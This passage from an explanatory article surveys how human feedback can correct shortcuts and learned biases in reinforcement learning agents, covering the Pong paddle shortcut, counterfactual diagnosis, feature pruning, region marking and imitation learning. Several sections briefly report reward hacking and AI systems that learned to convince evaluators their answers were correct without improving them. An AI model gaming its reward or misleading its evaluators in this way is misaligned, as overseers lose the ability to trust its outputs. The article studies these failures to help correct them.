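# Correcting learned biases in reinforcement learning agents with human feedback

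## Learned biases and what a correction can change

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated factory or a conversation, and receives a number that scores what happened. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Designers choose the score and the situations in which the agent practises, but they do not specify its behaviour, so it can find solutions they had not thought of. It can also learn unwanted habits, such as following a cue that merely happened to coincide with success.

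A person who notices such a habit can tell the agent to ignore the cue, demonstrate the task, take over the controls, nudge the agent, praise or punish it, or change the score. These responses act on different parts of the learning process, and each can introduce its own faults.

### States, rewards and the advantage

At every time step the agent observes a state s, such as the current picture on a game screen, and chooses an action a. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward r. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it.

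Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. In Pong, Atari's table-tennis game, a player gets +1 when the ball passes the opponent and −1 when it passes the player's own paddle, and nothing in between. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point received 60 steps later is worth about 0.55 of a point received immediately.

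Three further quantities recur in almost every method of correction, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the standard definitions. The value V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent keeps following its current policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a and then goes back to its policy. The advantage is the difference between them:

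A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose that in some state of Pong the policy moves the paddle up two-thirds of the time and down otherwise. The expected return is 0.5 for moving up and −0.4 for moving down. The value of the state is then 0.2, so the advantage of moving up is +0.3 and the advantage of moving down is −0.6. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities. They compare an action with the policy's current average behavior rather than with perfect play, so an action with a positive advantage early in training can have a negative one later, once the policy has improved.

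Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train many of the agents described below, estimates advantages from recorded play and adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more probable. The adjustment depends on which action worked well in which state, but it carries no information about which feature of the state made the action good. Many unwanted habits come from this missing information.

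### Learned biases and biased teachers

A learned bias is a systematic tendency that an agent acquired in training and that its designers did not intend. A correction is any human signal meant to change a learned bias that someone has already identified. The person who gives it is the teacher. A distortion is an unwanted change caused by the correction itself. For example, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) tried to help an agent at the Atari game Skiing by adding a reward based on its distance to the next pair of flags, but the agent learned to stop between the flags.

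The word "bias" also describes errors in human judgement, which need to be distinguished from the biases an agent learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The systems had learned what the feedback rewarded. The fault lay in the evaluators' judgement, and more feedback from the same evaluators would have reinforced the behaviour.

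An agent can still learn a bias from a teacher who never makes mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that is trained on labels that are always right to judge whether code is correct. The agent may learn to predict correctness or to predict what the human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training and differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

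### The Pong case

Researchers had tested learning agents on Pong, a very simple video game, for years before anyone noticed what many of those agents were doing. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on it with PPO for 20 million frames. Their conventional agents, which used a neural network to process the screen image, had mastered the game by the usual measure, with an average score of 16.4 compared with 14.6 for the human reference and −20.7 for random play.

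The same researchers discovered this with a second type of agent, which they had built for inspection. One component of the agent lists the objects on the screen with their positions, and another computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network then learns to choose actions from those relations, and the researchers convert that network into a decision tree that a person can read. In the Pong state they examined, the branch leading to the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

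The opponent's paddle indicates where the ball is because the game moves it up or down to follow the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions of the ball and the paddle every ten frames. The correlation was 99.6% by Pearson's coefficient, 99.5% by Spearman's and 96.4% by Kendall's (the latter two compare rank orders instead of raw positions). The ball also flickers on the screen while the paddle does not, which may have made the paddle the more reliable cue.

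A cue of this kind, which predicts success in training but is not what the task is about, is called a shortcut. Importance maps, the usual inspection tool, had not revealed it. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision, and for the conventional agents they highlighted the ball and both paddles, the same objects a sensible player would watch. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle affected the decision, but not what the agents used it for.

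To test the suspicion, the researchers made modified versions of the game, including NoEnemy, in which the opponent is invisible but plays as before. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the inspectable and the conventional agents, although the ball was still visible.

This result alone leaves some doubt, because a picture with a paddle missing is unlike anything from training, and a network may fail on strange pictures for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The other altered version, LazyEnemy, partly addresses this doubt because it keeps every object on the screen. As Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the program reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The opponent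 therefore stands still until the ball is on its way back. This makes the game, if anything, easier, so an agent that watches the ball should perform no worse.

Blüml and colleagues ran six publicly known algorithms on both versions, without any further training, and also asked untrained people to play.

| Player | Original Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
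| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People after brief practice | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

The first four algorithms learn action values and the next two learn a policy directly, so the fault occurs in both styles of learning. It is not inevitable, though, since the performance of IMPALA, which used a more elaborate network, barely dropped. PPO agents that received object masks instead of the raw picture dropped only from 18 to 12. The game and its reward were unchanged, so the form of the network and of its inputs seems to strongly affect which cue an agent relies on.

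The human scores are weaker evidence than they look. The players had practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played badly throughout and always played the altered game last, and the uncertainty ranges of their two scores overlap widely. Their scores support little more than the claim that LazyEnemy is no harder than Pong. The agents' losses are stronger evidence, since four of the six algorithms dropped by more than 30 points and C51 dropped by 18. Together with the decision tree, these losses make a persuasive case. Delfosse and colleagues later corrected their inspectable agent by removing the opponent from its inputs.

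### Wrong rewards and coinciding cues

The reward in Pong gives points to the player who gets the ball past the opponent, as the designers intended. Some other learned biases come from the reward itself, and they call for different treatment.

The proxy reward is the written reward function, which stands in for what the designer wants but may not match it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as behaviour that maximizes the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. In the Atari game Kangaroo, for example, punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue that the documentation presents as the game's aim, so an agent that only punches monkeys has learned its reward function correctly.

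Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. In CoinRun, for example, agents that had always found the coin in one place kept running there after researchers moved it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set three conditions for the term. In the new situation, the agent must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, must behave in a way that does not fit that goal, and must behave in a way that fits some other goal. "Goal" here describes only behaviour, so the network need not contain a representation of one.

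In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training an expert bot showed the way. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot, steering skilfully around obstacles, even though it collected one penalty after another and could observe its past rewards. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of capability rather than a wrong goal.

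The condition about capabilities matters for correcting the agent. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a small amount of tuning would make it perform the task well. By that definition, a modest amount of the right training could correct an agent with a misgeneralized goal, but it is hard to know what the right training is.

It is debatable whether Pong strictly qualifies as goal misgeneralization. The agents could be described as pursuing the goal "stay level with the opponent's paddle", but it is at least as natural to say that they pursued the right goal using a bad cue. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes roughly this distinction. It describes work on shortcuts as being about policies that rely on the wrong cue, and work on goal misgeneralization as being about wrong reward functions that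 would explain the behaviour. The difference matters little for correction, since in both cases the reward was right and the training situations failed to separate the cue from the goal.

A teacher can often tell whether a habit comes from a bad reward or from a cue that coincided with reward in training by checking the score in situations where the habit does harm. If the reward falls there, as it did in LazyEnemy, it already scores the behaviour as a failure, and the training situations are the more likely cause. If the reward stays high while the teacher dislikes the behaviour, the reward needs repair. The check is not conclusive because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the agent can then misgeneralize as well.

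### Why more of the same training does not help

Further training may not teach the Pong agent to follow the ball, even though the reward is right. Suppose one policy follows the ball and another follows the paddle. In any training state where both call for the same action, they earn the same reward and have the same advantages, so no adjustment computed from such states can favour one policy over the other. Once the agent is winning nearly every point, hardly any actions have a positive advantage to reinforce. According to Shah and colleagues, the policy that training produces then depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the network's starting values.

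Real training data is seldom perfectly ambiguous. In Pong the paddle lags slightly behind the ball, so a few frames separate the two. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how much such rare cases can be expected to help. They call a training situation, or level, non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the true one. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the unintended goal falls short of optimal on the true goal by more than an amount C.

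Returns here are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Practical training never finds the exact optimum, only a policy within some margin ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the misdirected policy is within that margin and training may return it. If the agent is then used in a world where the share of distinguishing levels is β, the theorem guarantees that some policy within the margin will fall short there by more than β × C. For example, when α is 1%, β is 100% and C is 0.5, some policy that loses at most 0.01 in training will lose more than 0.5 in use.

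The theorem shows only that this can happen. To see when it does, the researchers built small maze games, including one where a mouse seeks a piece of cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. Under ordinary training, with levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was about the same in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish game. There is no reason to expect the same thresholds outside these toy mazes, but the results show that a handful of counterexamples may be too few.

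Changing the mix of levels worked better than training for longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that keep replaying the levels on which the agent falls furthest below the best achievable return. In the corner maze, these methods trained mice to go for the cheese even when only 1% of the levels originally supplied were distinguishing ones. When none were, the methods had no such levels to replay unless they could also create them by editing others. A teacher who already knows about the bias can supply such situations on purpose.

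Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid game where an agent gathers apples and picks up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and so gathered fewer apples, although shields had never earned them a reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

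Preferences learned in earlier training can persist through retraining, though. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them in two stages with different target objects. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which it went to. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second target lacked. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. When the two targets shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and the preference for the new target's other feature grew less than it otherwise would have. We can't tell from this experiment whether the same holds for larger systems. If it does, a teacher who retrains an agent on a better objective should expect some of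 the old preference to remain, especially when the old cue is conspicuous and still present.

### Where a correction can enter

The learning process has four places at which a teacher can intervene.

- **The agent's inputs.** The policy π(a|s) can only use what the state s contains. A teacher who knows that a feature is irrelevant can remove it, vary it at random, or penalize the agent for depending on it. The reward and the task stay as they were. This suits a shortcut that the teacher can name, and it does little about a reward that pays for the wrong thing.
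- **Its example data.** The teacher can add situations in which the cue and the goal come apart, or demonstrations, meaning recorded examples of the teacher doing the task. Either way the agent learns from states in which following the cue is visibly the wrong choice.
- **Its actions while running.** In a takeover the teacher replaces the agent's actions with their own, and a nudge alters them only in part. The teacher sees the states that the agent's own habits lead to, which recorded examples may never reach. The learning algorithm then has to make something of actions that the agent did not choose.
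- **Its reward.** The teacher can rewrite the proxy reward or add terms to it, which is the direct remedy for reward hacking. Evaluative feedback, praise or punishment for what the agent has just done, often enters here as well. A person's praise may be closer to an advantage than to a reward, however, since people tend to judge an action against what they have come to expect of the agent.

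## Telling the agent which features should not matter

The most direct way to correct a shortcut is to tell the agent to ignore the feature it relies on. For the Pong agent, a teacher could say "the opponent's paddle should not matter". This statement covers every state in which the paddle appears, so in principle the teacher has to make it only once. It helps only if the teacher has picked the right feature and the agent's designers can use the statement to change the policy.

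### Whether people can name the cause

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people diagnose failures in three simulated environments: a simple navigation task, a set of rooms with keys and doors, and a robot arm that moves objects around a table. In each, a trained policy failed because something about the scene had changed, such as the colour of an object.

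In a pilot study with the robot arm, five people had to pick out the features that mattered to the task without any help, and none did better than chance. Two named too many features because they were unsure what would affect the robot. When the task was to put a flower on a pan, for example, they included the colours of both objects as well as their shapes. The other three named too few. When the task was to put an object on the blue pan, they chose the target's colour but not its shape, because it did not occur to them that the robot might face a blue target that was not a pan.

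Five people are too few to show how common each mistake is, but the mistakes cause different problems. A list that is too long leaves the agent with some of its unwanted sensitivity, while one that is too short could teach it to put things on anything blue.

The main experiment had 20 participants, who gave 240 responses. They watched a failed run and were asked which feature had caused the failure. They then watched a counterfactual run, in which the same policy succeeded because something in the scene was different. If a robot crashes while fetching a glass mug, the counterfactual might show it fetching a ceramic mug from the same spot. In all three environments, people identified the changed feature significantly more often with the counterfactual than without it. The improvement was largest for the robot arm, where objects could have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours. Participants apparently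 answered both before and after seeing the counterfactual, so some of the improvement may come from a second look at the same failure.

Whether a feature that caused a failure should matter depends on what the user wants. Suppose a robot fails on a blue object and would have succeeded on a red one. The user should tell it to ignore colour if any object would do, but not if they want the blue one. Peng and colleagues gave participants goals of both kinds. In the tasks where the changed feature did matter, participants correctly chose not to have the agent ignore it 79% of the time. The other 21% of their answers would have trained the agent to ignore something the task depended on. These participants had an explicit goal to check against, so a user with only a vague idea of what they want might do worse.

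### From one demonstration to many

The method behind the experiment, DFA for short, begins when the user sees the policy fail and demonstrates the task once from the same starting scene. The program describes that scene as a list of objects with their colours and shapes. It edits the list, for example by recolouring or removing an object, draws the edited scene and runs the unchanged policy in it. Among all possible edits, it looks for the one that changes the fewest features while satisfying, at every time step t,

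|aₜ(edited) − aₜ(user)| < ε

Here aₜ(user) is the user's action, aₜ(edited) is the policy's action in the edited scene, and ε is a small tolerance. The program finds the smallest change to the scene that would have made the policy act as the user did.

The user then watches that run and decides whether the changed feature should matter. If it should not, the program makes a copy of the demonstration for each value the feature can take, with the same actions in every copy. For the robot arm, if the user decides that colour is irrelevant, one demonstration can become 81. The policy then trains to imitate the user's actions in all the copies. Colour does not predict the actions in this data, so using it does not help the policy imitate them.

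Policies adapted faster when the edits were based on answers people gave with the help of counterfactuals than when they were based on unaided answers or random guesses. The researchers simulated these answers, applying the correct edit as often as participants had been right and a random edit otherwise, rather than running each person's answers through the whole process. A program supplied the demonstrations. The search tried every edit, and the objects in the scene had to be known in advance. The policies learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning. The study is good evidence that counterfactuals help people diagnose a failure, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary user could repair a reinforcement learning agent this way.

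Another option is for the software, rather than the user, to find the feature that needs correcting. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the user receives an explanation of which feature a robot arm's learned reward misrepresents, such as the laptop in the scene, and then gives demonstrations with that feature in mind.

### Deleting a feature from the inputs

If the agent's inputs are named features, the teacher can delete one. Delfosse and colleagues built their inspectable agents, Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), partly for this purpose. The policy learns about the game only from the lists of objects and relations.

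A teacher can prune these lists by removing an object, a property such as colour, or a type of relation such as speed. They can also block a relation for just one pair of objects, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles, or remove actions that serve no purpose in the game.

The Pong agent's decision tree had shown that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle. To correct this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent on the rest. The new agent played well both in ordinary Pong and in NoEnemy, where the opponent is invisible.

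The corrected agent never receives the opponent's position, so its inputs are the same whether or not the opponent is visible, and success in NoEnemy follows almost automatically. The result in ordinary Pong is more informative, because it was not obvious that an agent could win without knowing where its opponent was. Delfosse and colleagues explain that it can win by returning steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching.

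Pruning also shortened training from almost 8 hours to under 6 in Pong. In Kangaroo, which has many more objects and therefore many more relations to compute, it cut training from 21 hours to about 6.

The experts in this experiment were simulated. The researchers themselves decided which features were unimportant in each of the nine games, so the experiment does not show that an outside teacher could have made this correction. The agents also had a nearly perfect object detector, which read the positions of objects from the game's memory. To test how much this mattered, the researchers made the detector miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents that kept their neural network instead of converting it into a decision tree still learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. This is reassuring for Atari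 games, but detectors working on camera images can make larger and more systematic mistakes.

Another limitation is that the teacher can delete only features on the list. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), which concerns programs that grade language learners' speech, notes that many methods for removing a shortcut need the feature to be an explicit input, whether they delete it, change its weight or penalize the model's sensitivity to it. A conventional Pong agent receives only pixels, so the teacher has no "opponent" input to delete.

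### Marking what matters in the picture

For agents that work from pixels, a teacher can mark regions of the picture instead. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) presents one such method, EXPAND. After every few episodes, it replays one of the agent's recent games, and the teacher labels actions as good or bad and marks the objects that matter for the decision. Object detection and tracking software draws most of the outlines. In the driving game Enduro, for example, it outlines all the cars and lanes, and the teacher only has to deselect the irrelevant ones.

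The program then makes several copies of each picture in which everything outside the marked regions is blurred to a different degree. It uses these copies in two ways. First, it applies the teacher's verdict to the copies as well as to the original. A "good" verdict pushes the value of the action up towards that of the action the network currently prefers, and a "bad" verdict pushes it a fixed margin below the best alternative. Second, it adds a penalty for any difference between the action values in the original state s and those in its blurred copies f₁(s), …, f_g(s):

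L = (1/g) Σᵢ (1/|A|) Σₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)|

where |A| is the number of available actions. The penalty is zero only if blurring the unmarked regions has no effect on the action values.

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a simple taxi game and four Atari games. In the taxi game and Pong, it reached near-optimal play with about 35% less practice and feedback. In Enduro, it needed 80,000 game steps to reach a score that took a competing feedback method 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than training with good and bad verdicts alone. The headline reduction of over 30% in human feedback resulted from the agent needing less practice, since the program asked for feedback at fixed intervals.

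The benefit depended on the teacher's marks. Blurring whole pictures or cropping them at random did not help, and in some games it made learning worse. How the marks are used in training also matters. When the researchers instead penalized the network when its attention did not match the teacher's marks, it failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games.

In most of these experiments, a simulated teacher gave the feedback, using previously trained agents to supply the verdicts and hand-written rules to mark the objects. The only test with people used Enduro, with three runs per method and at most 30 minutes of interaction per run. Trainers gave slightly fewer verdicts when they also had to mark objects (an average of 2,026, compared with 2,405), but the agents that received the marks still learned faster.

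In the Pong experiment, the simulated teacher marked the ball and both paddles as relevant, so the feedback did not discourage the agent from following the opponent's paddle. Guan and colleagues wanted faster learning and had no reason to check for this. A human teacher would probably have marked the same objects, since a good player does watch the opponent. This is a problem for correcting biases, because marks on a picture can show which objects matter but not that the agent should use the opponent's position to aim rather than to find the ball.

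### Editing the agent's explanation

People can express more in sentences than in marks. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a system in which a bot playing a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* explains its decisions in a fixed template, and the user corrects the bot by editing the explanation. A typical explanation is that the bot is running right to make progress through the level, and that this is safe because the square ahead is empty and an enemy is a certain distance away. To choose which features to mention, the program gathers states of similar value in which the policy picks the same action, then reports the two feature values that occur most often. Users can also ask why the bot did not take some other action.

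Each part of the sentence is a menu. In one situation the researchers prepared, the bot ran into enemies whenever there were coins above it. In their example repair, the user changes the explanation to refer to the enemy's horizontal and vertical distance, the action to jumping right, and the goal to killing the enemy.

The program turns the edited sentence into a patch for the policy. It sets up a small practice environment that matches the features in the sentence and rewards the bot only for reaching the user's goal. The bot starts each attempt by taking the suggested action for a few steps. It then follows its old policy, except that it takes a random action 20% of the time, rising by 5 percentage points after each failure. Practice normally ends once the bot has reached the goal three times. The program then computes a new policy from this experience and copies it into every state that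 shares the features in the sentence. The whole process takes between 5 and 30 seconds.

Thirteen people without expertise in reinforcement learning tried the system on a level where the bot got stuck in three places. Twelve got the bot through the level, and they spent an average of about 25 minutes on the three repairs. Only eight could make every change they wanted, partly because the bot's list of features could not express some of the changes. For comparison, the researchers trained eight new bots with modified rewards, which took between 3 and 7 hours each. Two of these solved none of the problems, and the other six solved all but the one with the coins. The study had no group that repaired the bot without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped.

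In this system, users name the features that should matter, and the patch ignores all the others. This makes the correction efficient, but if a user tells the bot to jump when an enemy is at a certain distance and leaves out cliffs, the patch will also apply at the edge of a cliff. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also warn that patches with contradictory goals can produce unwanted behaviour if they affect similar states. They suggest letting users choose whether a patch applies everywhere or only where they made it.

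Giving reasons can also make advice about which action to take more useful. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent asks an expert for advice in states where it is very uncertain. The expert either gave only the preferred action or also named the facts about the state that justified it. Naming the facts raised policy fidelity, which measures how closely the agent follows the intended policy, from 75% to 100% in a version of Kangaroo with a monkey and from 44% to 75% in a simplified version of Seaquest. The agent also needed fewer queries because it could apply the same advice to any state in which the named facts held.

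### Features that turn out to be needed

A feature that is useless in one situation may be essential in another. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of colour, which is irrelevant in Pong but distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones in MsPacman. They also note that the features an agent needs can change during training if later stages of a game introduce new challenges. Deleting a feature that the agent doesn't need at first could then prevent it from learning the later stages.

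The opponent's paddle in Pong is a borderline case, because an agent that cannot perceive the opponent cannot aim away from it. This did not matter against Atari's built-in opponent, which steep shots can beat, but it could matter against a better one. SCoBots also allow blocking only the relation between the two paddles, which might preserve more useful information. But the decision tree could then compare each paddle's position with fixed thresholds and partly reconstruct the relation.

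Even a true shortcut can carry useful information. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four artificial cues, including a coloured tint and a border, that each agreed with the correct answer 95% of the time. Alavi then retrained the classifiers on pictures in which some of the cues varied at random. On pictures in which only the randomized cues had pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 8.5 points as Alavi randomized more cues, mostly at the last one, although the simplest version of Alavi's theory predicted no further loss. The losses came from pictures in which the animal was hard to recognize and the classifiers had been relying on the remaining cues. The paddle in Pong may have helped in a similar way, since it stayed visible when the ball flickered.

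### The next cue in line

When a teacher removes one shortcut, the agent may rely on another instead of learning the task. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists this as an open challenge. The best evidence for this comes from image classifiers.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, created pictures of cars to be classified as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The pictures contained two shortcuts: the background and an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each shortcut matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. After ordinary training, accuracy was 97.6% on pictures with the usual mixture of cues. It was about 15 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11 points lower when only the object was, and 69 points lower when both were.

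The researchers then applied four correction methods that require someone to label the shortcut in each picture. When the labels covered both shortcuts, all four methods reduced reliance on both. When they covered only one, every method increased the loss from the other shortcut by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. In the most extreme case, resampling the training data to counteract the object cue eliminated the loss from misleading objects but increased the loss from misleading backgrounds from 15 points to 60.

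Partial corrections still helped in the same experiments. When both cues were misleading, the loss in accuracy shrank in all eight cases where a method had labels for only one shortcut.

Alavi's theory explains how both can be true. In its simplified model, each cue adds a fixed weight for or against the correct answer, and the classifier is right if the total weight for that answer is greater than the total against it. Suppose the object has a weight of 2, the background 4 and a watermark 3. The table shows the margin in favour of the correct answer, so a negative number means a mistake.

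| Misleading cues | Nothing removed | Background removed | Both cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark only | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Background only | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Both | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |

Removing the background creates a new mistake in the first row, where the background had outweighed a misleading watermark. In general, removing a cue of weight w spoils a case if the cue supported the correct answer and the margin was positive but no larger than w. The worst-case margin still improves with every removal, from −5 to −1 to 2.

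In the version of the model that describes ordinary statistical fitting, removing the background does not increase the watermark's weight. The watermark decides more cases only because the background no longer offsets it. This suggests that an agent can appear to have switched to a new shortcut when it has been using that shortcut all along.

Experiments with neural networks mostly matched the model. Alavi trained one to classify bird photographs that contained two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting for the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. On the worst group of pictures, correcting for one shortcut raised accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% or 85.8%, depending on the shortcut, and correcting for both raised it to 98.2%.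 The side effects can be much larger when there are more shortcuts. In a test with eight artificial shortcuts, correcting for four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

General penalties on a model's weights do not avoid the problem. In experiments on synthetic data, *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that such penalties fail when the shortcut is correlated with relevant concepts that nobody has named. Under one common penalty, which favours models that use few inputs, the model put all the weight on the shortcut because the shortcut carried about as much information as two of the unnamed concepts together.

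No published experiment seems to have measured this displacement in reinforcement learning agents. The Pong correction is a weak test because, with the opponent gone, little was left on the screen except the ball and the agent's own paddle. Other games offer more cues, and Blüml and colleagues found that agents performed much worse on simplified versions of many of them, so agents with several shortcuts are probably common. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained tool-using language-model agents with reinforcement learning and found that they learned to choose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt. The habit largely disappeared when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time. If the same holds after a teacher removes a stronger cue, any remaining cues that are only weakly correlated with the task may do little harm.

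In Alavi's model, a teacher only has to remove enough shortcuts for the real feature to outweigh the rest combined, and removing the heaviest first is the quickest way to do this. The teacher should check again after each correction, since a strong shortcut can hide a weaker one. In one of Alavi's runs on the bird photographs, an automated search found the watermark only after the correction for the background. Several shortcuts can also hide each other. With eight cues in place, changing any one of them rarely altered a decision, so a test that looked for altered decisions found nothing in three runs out of five. A test that measured changes in the strength of the network's preference found all eight. DFA's search for a small edit that changes the agent's behaviour could have the same problem.

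Teachers can correct several shortcuts together. Li and colleagues trained a separate final layer of the network for each type of altered picture, along with a classifier that estimates which alteration is present and weights the layers accordingly. On the car pictures, this reduced the losses to about 2 points for misleading backgrounds, 3 for misleading objects and 6 for both. The method requires someone to identify every type of shortcut in advance.

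### Wrong verdicts

A teacher's mistakes also do more harm when shortcuts remain in place. Alavi studied a setting in which one program edits training pictures and a second program approves the edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. The second program sometimes wrongly approves an edit, such as one that replaces the bird with one of the other class but keeps the old label. The model then learns that the bird does not matter. A user who wrongly declares a feature irrelevant in DFA causes the same kind of damage.

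For the simplified model, Alavi derived the largest share of wrong approvals that still leaves the classifier correct whenever the real feature is intact, whichever shortcuts are misleading:

δ* = (p − q) / (2p − 1)

Here p is the probability that the real feature points to the correct answer in training, and q is the combined strength of the remaining shortcuts, expressed as a probability. If no shortcuts remain, q is 0.5, and if one remains, q is the probability that it points to the correct answer. With p = 0.95, the classifier can tolerate up to 50% wrong approvals when no shortcuts remain, but only about 5.6% when one remains that is right 90% of the time.

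The results on the bird photographs were similar. When the correction addressed only the background, a 5% rate of wrong approvals lowered accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. Wrong approvals affected the classifier less when the correction also addressed the watermark.

The more strictly a training method enforces a verdict, the more harm a wrong verdict does. Alavi's method penalized any difference between the network's predictions on the original and the edited picture, much as EXPAND does. When 10% of the approvals were wrong, accuracy on the worst group was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

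A simple check caught the worst of these mistakes. Before training, Alavi's procedure checked a random sample of approved edits of each type and discarded any type with too many errors. All 50 sampled edits that swapped the bird were bad, so that type was discarded. Without the check, accuracy on the worst group was 85.6% instead of 98.2%. A human teacher could similarly look through a few edited scenes before the agent trains on them. For example, a user who has told a robot to ignore shape might reconsider after seeing an edited copy of their own demonstration in which the robot puts the flower on a blue shoe.

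## Showing the right behaviour

A teacher who cannot name the feature that misleads an agent may still be able to record themselves doing the task well. Such demonstrations also suit agents that receive only pixels. However, a recording shows the teacher's actions but not the reasons for them, so an agent can imitate it almost perfectly while still relying on the wrong cue.

### Why imitation drifts off course

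Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It pairs each recorded state with the action the teacher took there, and trains a policy to predict the action from the state. Training needs no reward, and it minimizes the policy's average error over the states the teacher visited.

Once the policy is running, its own actions affect its next inputs. One wrong turn can take a driving agent to the edge of the road, a position that never appears in a good driver's recordings. The agent has no examples to follow there, so it is likely to make further mistakes.

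Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how costly this can be. Suppose a task lasts T steps (its horizon), each step costs between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy π chooses differently from the teacher in a share ε of the teacher's states. If J stands for the expected total cost, then

J(π) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

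The policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and that mistake can spoil up to T further steps. Its regret, meaning how much worse it does than the teacher, can therefore grow with the square of the horizon. This growth does occur in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which a program makes each prediction from the previous item. Their formula implies that a program with a 1% error rate on correct inputs will make about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it works from its own outputs.

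DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) collects the teacher's advice in the states that the learner reaches. The first policy learns from ordinary demonstrations. In each later round, the program runs the current policy, and the teacher labels each state the policy visited with the action the teacher would have taken. The program adds these labels to the earlier data and trains a new policy on all of it. The learner stays in control, unlike in a takeover, where the teacher gives short demonstrations from wherever the agent has ended up.

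After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε′ + a constant

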